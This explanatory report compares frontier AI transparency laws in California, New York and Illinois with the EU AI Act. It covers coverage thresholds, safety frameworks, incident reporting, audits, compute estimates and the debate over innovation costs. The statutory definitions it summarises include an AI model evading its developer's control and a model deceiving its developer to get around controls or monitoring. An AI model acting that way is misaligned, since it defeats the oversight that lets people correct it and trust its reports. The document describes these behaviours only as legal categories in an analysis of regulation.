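# Frontier AI Transparency Laws: The Trade-off Between Innovation and Protection from Catastrophic Risk

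## What the laws require and which developers they cover

Frontier AI transparency laws require developers of the AI models trained with the most computation to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the government, but do not require a licence to build or release those models. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face the strictest requirements. Companies whose models took less computation to train than a fixed threshold have no obligations under these laws.

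Three US states have passed frontier AI transparency laws. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would revise it. She signed the revision on 27 March 2026. It brought the act into line with California's, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explained in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

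California's legislature gave its reasons in the statute itself, which is reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The legislature found that the major developers already published safety plans voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. It wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It conceded that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

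### Which developers the laws cover

Two thresholds determine which developers the laws cover, and all three states use the same ones. The first is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The laws define a foundation model as one that learns from a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to many tasks. A foundation model becomes a frontier model when its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer count towards the total, so a model can exceed the threshold after its original training run has ended.

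A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or started to train a frontier model, so some duties begin before the model is finished. In California and New York, the developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computing power. That wording seems to exclude a company that only fine-tunes someone else's frontier model.

The second threshold is revenue. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million, from any line of business, in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A frontier start-up with almost no sales is therefore a large frontier developer if a company with enough revenue controls it, but a minority investment without control does not make it one. A developer that first passes $500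 million in the middle of 2026 takes on the heavier duties on 1 January 2027.

California's Department of Technology must review these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and recommend changes to the legislature.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties concern one legal term. Catastrophic risk in SB 53 means "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will "materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". Property damage of more than $1 billion also qualifies. Either way the harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of the following:

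- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or done something on its own that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that a person could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of shares is not property damage, so a stock-market loss cannot push an incident past the $1 billion threshold.

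Many common complaints about AI fall outside this definition, including discrimination, copying of artists' work, and fraud against individuals on an ordinary scale. A thousand separate small injuries would not meet it either, because they would not arise from one incident. New York and Illinois adopted the definition and its exclusions nearly word for word.

### California's duties, one by one

The central document is the frontier AI framework, which only large frontier developers must write. It must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside evaluators, protects model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) from theft, and manages models it uses only internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish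 the new version with a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 leaves the content of the framework largely to the developer, which chooses its own capability thresholds and safeguards. The statute sets no minimum standard for either. However, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and breaking its published commitments is a violation. For example, a company that promises a specific test before each release can be fined for skipping it. Companies that promise less therefore have fewer commitments they can be penalized for breaking.

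Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the company's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps they took under the framework. A company can put all this in the system card or model card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a model.

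A developer must publish a transparency report on a model only if it deploys the model, which means making it available to third parties. Use by the company's own staff is not deployment, and neither is sharing a model with an outside group mainly for evaluation or development. A developer could therefore run a powerful model internally for months without having to publish a transparency report on it. To address this gap, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

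Incident reporting applies to every frontier developer. The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

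The first three require actual harm, and only the fourth can cover a near miss. Theft of a model's weights is not on the list if it injures no one.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but from 1 January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of them each year.

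Developers have a separate duty to be truthful. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead others about their compliance with their frameworks. These prohibitions do not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

The whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such reports. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to act on the matter, but not reports to journalists. California's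 general whistleblower law still protects other employees.

An employee who sues need only show that the protected disclosure probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass the reports to officers and directors each quarter. The definitions in this part are broader than elsewhere in the act. They refer to foundation models in general, and unauthorised access to model weights counts as an incident even when it results only in property damage.

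Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 does not require the state to approve redactions before publication.

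Under SB 53, large frontier developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can bring a case. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish a basic transparency report, but the penalty section does not cover them, so SB 53 sets no fine if they fail to do so.

The act's most direct provision for innovation is CalCompute, a planned public cloud computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power for AI research. SB 53 creates a 14-member consortium of academics, labour representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts to design the cluster, which would preferably sit within the University of California, and to report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The consortium will not build the cluster, and according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), even the planning goes ahead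 only if the legislature appropriates money for it.

### What New York does differently

New York's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are nearly identical to California's, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical. The ten topics are the same, but New York's amended text, *S. 8828*, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California's requires a description of how it "approaches" them. Whether the different wording has any effect will depend on how New York enforces it.

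Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. The period also starts earlier than California's, because it runs from when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

New York also created an office to administer its law, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. DIGIT receives the reports and can write rules, including additional reporting or publication requirements. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power under SB 53. The radio station WRFA, in *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, reported the appointment of DIGIT's first full-time employee in September 2026. A research centre at Binghamton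 University will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

Large frontier developers must register with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They must file a disclosure statement listing their owners and contacts, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Failure to file costs $1,000 a day. Registration is the closest New York comes to licensing, but the act does not let the office refuse a filing because it considers a model unsafe. The registration portal is already open, and The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

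Fines again apply only to large frontier developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act has no whistleblower section. It exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI. The state has codified it as Article 44-B of the General Business Law, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027.

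### What Illinois adds

Illinois keeps the 72-hour deadline, the registration duty and the two-step fines, and its whistleblower rules are close to California's. It also requires an annual independent audit, a duty with "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither the company nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of the company's published documents and whatever else it reasonably needs, though the company may require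 the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

The audit checks whether the developer has done what the act's section on frameworks and transparency reports requires, which includes following its own framework, and whether its internal controls work. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is strict enough or to run new tests on the model. The audit does not cover incident reporting, which is in a different section.

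The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Registration and whistleblower protection begin then, but the framework publication and audit requirements start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The enrolled text gives no later date for transparency reports or incident reports, so those appear to start in 2027 as well. The delay to the framework matters less for large developers because California already requires nearly the same document.

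| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Published framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Basic transparency report | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Risk summaries in that report | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
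| Internal-use risk summaries to the state | Large developers, quarterly or on a schedule they set | Large developers, quarterly unless the office agrees otherwise | Large developers, quarterly unless the agency agrees otherwise |
| Incident reports | All, within 15 days | All, within 72 hours | All, within 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
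| Registration and fee | None | Large developers, every two years | Large developers, every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | None | None | Large developers, every year |
| Maximum fine (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

Lawyers have described the overlap among the three laws differently. In April 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models (2026)* treated New York's law as another distinct state standard, mainly because of its 72-hour deadline. After Illinois acted, Davis Wright Tremaine called the three laws "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard. The laws do have similar definitions and require similar documents, but their deadlines, regulators and audit requirements differ, so a company can comply with all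 three only by meeting the strictest version of each requirement.

Under all three laws, developers may also be able to meet some or all of the state requirements by complying with federal rules. California and New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own. Illinois would accept federal compliance for the whole act, but only under a federal standard that also requires independent audits.

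### The European Union's lower line

Developers that sell in Europe face an older and broader law, the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024 as Regulation 2024/1689. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents without undue delay, and to keep the model and its infrastructure secure. Providers must therefore act as well as disclose, whatever their revenue. Under the adopted timetable, these duties applied from August 2025, and the Commission's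 power to fine followed in August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover ($60 million for a company with revenue of $2 billion) or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Four developers, two models

The compute test is easy to apply with a common rule of thumb, which estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). Each parameter takes part in about six operations per token, about two (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training process works out how to adjust the parameter. For models that send each token through only part of the network, the number of parameters in the formula includes only the active ones, those used for a given token. The state laws do not prescribe this formula or any other method of counting compute.

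Take a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

That is 20 percent above the line, so it is a frontier model. Now take a model with 50 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

The second model's training compute is one-eleventh of the threshold. A model of that size would need to be trained on more than 330 trillion tokens to count as a frontier model.

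Suppose a company with revenue of $2 billion trains the first model. It is a large frontier developer, so all the requirements apply to it. California requires the framework, the full transparency report, the quarterly summaries, incident reports and the anonymous channel for employees. The company must also register in New York and Illinois from January 2027 and undergo the Illinois audit from 2028.

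If a company with revenue of $40 million trains the same model, and no larger company controls it, it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish the short transparency report, report critical safety incidents, not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and follow the whistleblower rules in California and Illinois. It needs no framework, registration or audit. The three civil penalty sections described above do not apply to it, although in California an employee who suffers retaliation can still sue.

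Neither the company with $2 billion in revenue nor the one with $40 million has any obligations under the state laws if the second model is the largest it has ever trained or begun to train. The revenue test applies only to companies that have already met the compute test, so revenue makes no difference here.

Small changes in training can move a developer from one group to another. If the trillion-parameter model had been trained on 16 trillion tokens, its compute would have been 9.6 × 10^25, just under the 10^26 threshold, and another 5 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning would have put it over. The smaller model would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 if it were trained on 34 trillion tokens instead of 30 trillion. Both companies would then fall under the EU's presumption of systemic risk but still have no obligations under the California, New York or Illinois laws.

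## The case that disclosure by the largest developers protects the public at low cost

Supporters of the three laws argue that AI developers, left alone, would tell the public too little about the dangers of their models, and that making the largest developers publish more would cost them little. Both arguments developed in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reproduces much of his veto message. Newsom agreed with SB 1047's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do and how they were developing.

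Newsom then asked three experts to lead a study: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which their working group published in June 2025, recommended public disclosure, outside checks on what companies disclose, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. It took no position on any bill. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) presented SB 53 as building on that work. He wanted it to balance innovation with public safety and to give other governments a blueprint while the country had no national standard.

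Supporters include groups that often oppose regulation. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, writes in the institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency is "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving companies room to experiment. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was the first large AI company to back the bill, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

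The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than disclosure and would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The case for relying on disclosure therefore fits the law as revised in 2026 better than the version the legislature first passed.

### What developers know and outsiders do not

A developer can test a frontier model for months before anyone outside the company uses it. The developer's staff know which dangerous tasks the model completed and which safeguards failed, while outsiders learn mostly what the company chooses to publish. Economists call this asymmetric information. The problem is worse when the side that knows more also profits from the product, because it has a reason to leave out bad news.

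Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index as evidence of the gap. The index scores 14 major developers on how much they make public. On average, they scored 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for what they did to reduce those risks, 32 percent for how they obtained their training data, and 15 percent for the effects of their models after release. The frontier laws address only part of this gap, because they do not require developers to disclose where training data came from or how widely each industry uses a model.

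The California Report on Frontier AI Policy argues that earlier disclosure and independent checks would have let governments act sooner on the harms of tobacco and fossil fuels. By the mid-1950s, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer or early death. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. In the energy industry, a 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute connected carbon dioxide to rising temperatures. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

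Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies. The two cases show that companies can hide serious dangers for decades, but not how often they do so. Tobacco is also an awkward precedent for a law that relies on disclosure. In 1966 the United States required a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", which tobacco companies had lobbied for in place of stronger warnings. Bommasani and colleagues therefore call transparency necessary but insufficient, and want independent verification of what companies say.

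### Why the market may not correct the problem

Customers who dislike a chatbot's answers can switch to another one, but most of the people a catastrophe would hurt have no such choice, because they need not be customers. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, the victims may never have used the model, and a company that bought it to write software had little reason to pay extra for safeguards against biological weapons. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a driver can reduce her own risk by wearing a seat belt, but nobody can individually opt out of AI's effects on society once companies have deployed it widely.

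Lawsuits can make a company pay for some of the harm it does to outsiders. But a company worth $5 billion cannot pay for $50 billion of damage, so the public bears part of the risk whatever a court decides. Lawsuits also tend to come late. The largest American tobacco companies settled with the states in 1998, more than 40 years after early research on the harms of smoking, and agreed to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the next 25 years.

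Competition can make the problem worse. Suppose two developers are about to release similar models, and each could spend another month testing whether its model helps with biological weapons. A developer that skips this testing reaches the market first, and its customers, who mostly want help with code, see no difference. Each company may therefore skip the tests even if both would prefer that everyone ran them.

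Anthropic (2025) gave as a main reason for endorsing SB 53 that developers of increasingly powerful models could otherwise face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. If the law makes disclosure compulsory for all large developers, none gains an advantage by publishing less. Bommasani and colleagues argue that when companies publish their safety measures and someone verifies them, customers and critics can see who falls short, so companies compete to do better in a "race to the top". Their argument depends on verification, and only Illinois requires an independent audit.

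Companies had already made many of the relevant promises voluntarily. Several had published safety frameworks with thresholds that would trigger specific precautions, and developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that it was not yet clear whether companies would be held to these declarations. A company that breaks a voluntary promise can get bad publicity, but usually no regulator can penalize it. The three state laws make such promises binding on large developers.

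### Evidence for later laws

Supporters also defend disclosure as a way to find out whether stricter rules are necessary. Bommasani and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", a term they take from an international scientific report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments that act on weak evidence may impose ineffective rules, but waiting for strong evidence may leave them unprepared for a sudden jump in AI capabilities. A disclosure law is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence before governments know enough to write detailed safety standards.

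Much of the evidence available to the working group came from the companies. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. In a press release, Wiener used the working group's summary of such reports to argue that the companies themselves acknowledged growing catastrophic risks. Without voluntary disclosure, the legislature would have known much less about these risks, and nothing required the companies to keep disclosing.

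Bommasani and colleagues list three ways a government can use this information. It can check models before buying them, decide whether current safety practice leaves a gap that needs a new rule, and direct limited enforcement staff towards the companies that most need attention. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, described what happens when a government lacks such information. After weeks of federal decisions following the release of Anthropic's Mythos 5, he complained of ad hoc reactions with no clear standard and said that the country had no reliable way to measure frontier AI risk.

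Incident reports add information about what happens after testing. Aviation and medicine have long used them to find hazards that nobody predicted. A company bears most of the cost only when it has something to report. Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a narrow list of reportable events, because a broad one can overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, and widening it as they learn. SB 53's short list of critical safety incidents fits that advice. Bommasani and colleagues also acknowledge that some evidence suggests companies and professionals often fail to file even compulsory reports, and that the federal government expects its own system for reporting cyber incidents to cost billions of dollars over ten years.

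The argument for acting early draws on the history of the internet. Its designers built it for a small community of users who trusted one another, and researchers warned about poor computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student lost control of a program he had written, the Morris worm, and it compromised 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. By the time the internet had become a commercial network, its basic design was much harder to change. Disclosure requirements are easier to introduce while companies are still deciding how to assess their models, and a legislature can tighten them later.

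Disclosure protects the public from a catastrophe only if useful evidence arrives beforehand. When a law is aimed at single incidents that kill or injure more than 50 people, regulators cannot count on many smaller accidents to warn them. SB 53's summaries of internal risk and its reporting rule for deceptive models could provide some warning, but its other incident categories apply only after harm has occurred.

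### Why supporters expect the cost to be small

SB 53 sets no minimum standard for tests or safeguards, whereas SB 1047 would have required the ability to shut a model down and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Anthropic contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates." Under SB 53, a company that finds a better test can adopt it without state permission. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, although legislatures can agree on a design before anyone knows how well it works.

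Supporters also point out that large developers already do much of the work that disclosure requires. Anthropic publishes a system card for each major model and a Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it evaluates models and adds safeguards as they become more capable. The company says that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft have adopted similar approaches. For a developer that already tests its models and writes up the results, the extra cost is mainly legal review, record-keeping and reports to the state. A developer that does neither would pay much more.

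Small companies are mostly outside the law. Anthropic argued that start-ups are less likely to build powerful models and should not carry unnecessary burdens. The legislature partly met that concern in the September 2025 amendments, which raised the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million. Few new companies can afford to train a model above the compute threshold. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* predicts that some start-ups will adopt the practices anyway, as investors, buyers and corporate customers come to see them as normal. If that happens, safer habits would spread without any legal duty, but start-ups would still bear some of the cost despite the exemption.

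Companies may also redact trade secrets. In his statement in the committee's bill analysis, Wiener said that companies publish their frameworks "in redacted form to protect intellectual property". He also cited CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, and argued that SB 53 would let California demonstrate "that safety does not stifle success".

Newsom's evidence for this is weaker than the reasoning. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) notes that the state is home to 32 of the 50 top AI companies and had 15.7 percent of US job postings for AI work in 2024. Those figures describe an industry that grew before SB 53 existed, so they cannot show how the law affects it.

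Bommasani and colleagues use seat belts, building codes and pesticide rules to argue that industries can thrive under regulation. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, the federal government required belts in new cars from 1968, and belts have since saved thousands of lives a year without making cars unaffordable. But all three examples are direct safety requirements, so while they are good evidence that regulation need not ruin an industry, they are little help in judging whether disclosure is the best kind of regulation. Someone who wanted California to set minimum safety standards for AI could use the same examples.

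### Transparency and the values it can conflict with

Bommasani and colleagues identify five values that people often say conflict with transparency, and propose a way to limit the damage to each.

| Value | How disclosure could harm it | What Bommasani and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | It could reveal personal information | Ask mainly about models and company practices, which seldom involves personal information |
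| Security | It could show attackers where a system is weak | Publish general descriptions of risks, and warn those who can fix a specific flaw before publishing its details |
| Intellectual property and trade secrets | It could help competitors copy a company's methods | Publish what competitors already know, and give more sensitive material to the government in confidence |
| Freedom of expression | The state would be compelling companies to speak | Require factual and uncontroversial information, without an undue burden |
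| Innovation | Reporting could delay other work | Ask for information companies already produce, and avoid duplicate reports |

Their most important claim about cost is that AI companies are not yet at the Pareto frontier between transparency and innovation. A company is at this frontier if it cannot have more of one without giving up some of the other. If the claim is right, AI companies can still improve at least one without reducing the other.

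For example, suppose a company has written an internal assessment of whether its model could help someone make a chemical weapon. If the general conclusions contain nothing that a competitor or an attacker could use, publishing them would inform the public and take only a few hours of staff time. Publishing the details of a new training method, however, could let rivals copy it. Bommasani and colleagues believe that developers still hold plenty of information they could publish without harm, because the industry is young and has not settled on norms for disclosure. They conclude that transparency can increase "at minimal, if any, cost" to the other values.

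They defend this claim by reasoning, without measurements. A low score on the Transparency Index shows that companies withhold a great deal, but not how much of a burden publishing it would be. The claim seems plausible for test results and descriptions of safeguards, especially when competitors publish similar material. It is less convincing for freedom of expression, because a developer's assessment of catastrophic risk contains judgments that other experts may dispute, and courts are more likely to uphold compulsory disclosure of plain facts. The claim is also limited to the present. As companies publish the information that is easiest to share, what remains will be more sensitive, and the next requirement will probably be a greater burden than the last.

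Bommasani and colleagues also discuss the opposite worry, "transparency washing", or pursuing transparency without any substantive improvement. A company could publish a long safety framework without changing its conduct, and lawmakers could cite the framework as proof that they had dealt with the problem. They recommend making disclosures public, so that journalists and researchers can use them, and having a concrete plan for analysing them and basing later decisions on the findings.

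SB 53 only partly follows that advice, because incident reports and summaries of internal risk stay confidential and no California office is responsible for judging whether a framework is good enough. New York follows it more closely, since its new office plans to review the frameworks.

### What the laws add to voluntary disclosure

Supporters of a disclosure law largely accept that the largest developers already publish safety plans, which raises the question of what requiring them to do so will change. Brookings describes much of SB 53 as codifying what major companies already claim to do, and Anthropic says the bill formalises practices that it and many other developers follow.

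Supporters mainly reply that the law matters when a company wants to stop following its own safety framework. Suppose a developer has committed to running a particular test before every release, and a rival is about to launch a better model. Under a voluntary system, the developer could skip the test and say nothing. Under SB 53, it risks a penalty and a public court case unless it runs the test or openly changes its framework. A company can still weaken its commitments, but the law makes it much harder to do so quietly. The fine may not be much of a deterrent, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue and a smaller share for larger companies.

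The laws also apply to large developers that have published little. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that existing model cards vary widely in detail, which can give the false impression that some models are safer than others. Requiring every large developer to cover the same topics should make their documents easier to compare, but it will not make them equally informative, because SB 53 does not say how much detail a company must give about its tests. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it asked for more detail about tests and safeguards, and for regulators to have the power to update the rules as the technology develops. It also warned that the compute threshold might miss some powerful models.

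Some of the duties, including compulsory incident reports and the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, have no real equivalent in a voluntary safety plan. The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois also work better because the framework is binding. Bommasani and colleagues point out that many existing whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may be legal. Once the law requires a developer to follow its framework, that breach is illegal, and a safety employee who reports it through the proper channels has legal protection.

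Supporters' claims that the law protects the public and that it costs little are in some tension. The law costs a company very little when the company already wants to do what the law requires, but then the law also changes very little. It protects the public most when a company would rather cut its testing or publish less, and complying then means giving up the time or money the company hoped to save. Supporters can consistently say that the cost is low today and that the main benefit is insurance against companies doing less later, but they cannot assume the cost will stay low if competition intensifies.

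Anthropic's endorsement is limited evidence on this point. The company was already paying to produce these documents, so it had less to lose from a mandate than a rival that published less, and it stood to gain if that rival had to catch up. Its argument about competition may still be right. A month of extra testing does less damage to a developer's position when its competitors have to keep their promises too, but only if they have made comparable promises and the laws apply to them.

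## The case that the laws chill innovation

Opponents think most of the burden of disclosure laws comes from the caution that legal duties create and the stricter laws that may follow. Supporters see the burden mainly as producing documents that large developers already produce. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed letters from both camps in July 2025, and a second CalChamber letter in September. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI start-ups, has argued more generally against compulsory disclosure.

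### Which objections concern SB 1047

Many of the criticisms were aimed at SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, and some do not apply to a disclosure law. Besides requiring a way to shut models down, SB 1047 tied penalties to the cost of training. If a model caused death or serious damage, its developer could have been fined up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train it for a first offence, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model with $100 million of computing costs, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and then $30 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation and sets no penalty for the harm itself.

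Fei-Fei Li, who later co-led the working group whose report shaped SB 53, wrote in *Fortune* that SB 1047's "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community. The worry was that a developer cannot switch off copies of a model running on other people's computers. Lovely called her claim false in *Lies and deception*. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, so the objection does not apply to it.

In its letter about SB 53, the Chamber of Progress criticised a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which was in the earlier bill, SB 1047, but not in the September text of SB 53. The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) was still printing that letter on 12 September. The letter's other complaints, about vague terms and paperwork, are more relevant to SB 53.

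### Legal review and release dates

The simplest cost is legal review. Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, argues in *AI Model Facts* that penalties for inaccurate or incomplete disclosures make compliance "extraordinarily expensive", because a company has to pay people to make sure there are no errors. A large company may have thousands of lawyers, but a start-up may not even have a general counsel, so the work falls on people who would otherwise be building the product. Perault expects this to leave the market with fewer competitors in the long term.

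Under SB 53, a large developer's lawyers would have to compare each published risk summary with the underlying test results, because a materially misleading statement is a violation. They would also have to justify each redaction and confirm that the company had run every test its framework promises. CalChamber's coalition objected in its September letter that a "possible paperwork error" could cost $1 million, and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty. The July draft, with the committee's proposed amendments, would have partly met these concerns by capping fines for unknowing, harmless violations at $10,000 and giving first offenders 30 days to fix them. The September text cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, but replaced the lower tiers with a single cap and a general instruction to consider severity. A company that makes a harmless mistake may therefore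 have less protection under the final law than under the draft, although the final law excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith.

Legal review can also delay a release, because the transparency report must be published no later than the model. This happens only when the lawyers finish after the engineers do. If they finish a week later each time, a company that issues five new or substantially modified models a year loses five weeks. In July CalChamber's coalition asked the legislature to drop the separate report and let companies rely on their existing model cards, with a high-level summary of their evaluations. The legislature largely agreed, but the deadline remains, so a company that would rather publish its model card a month after release can no longer do so.

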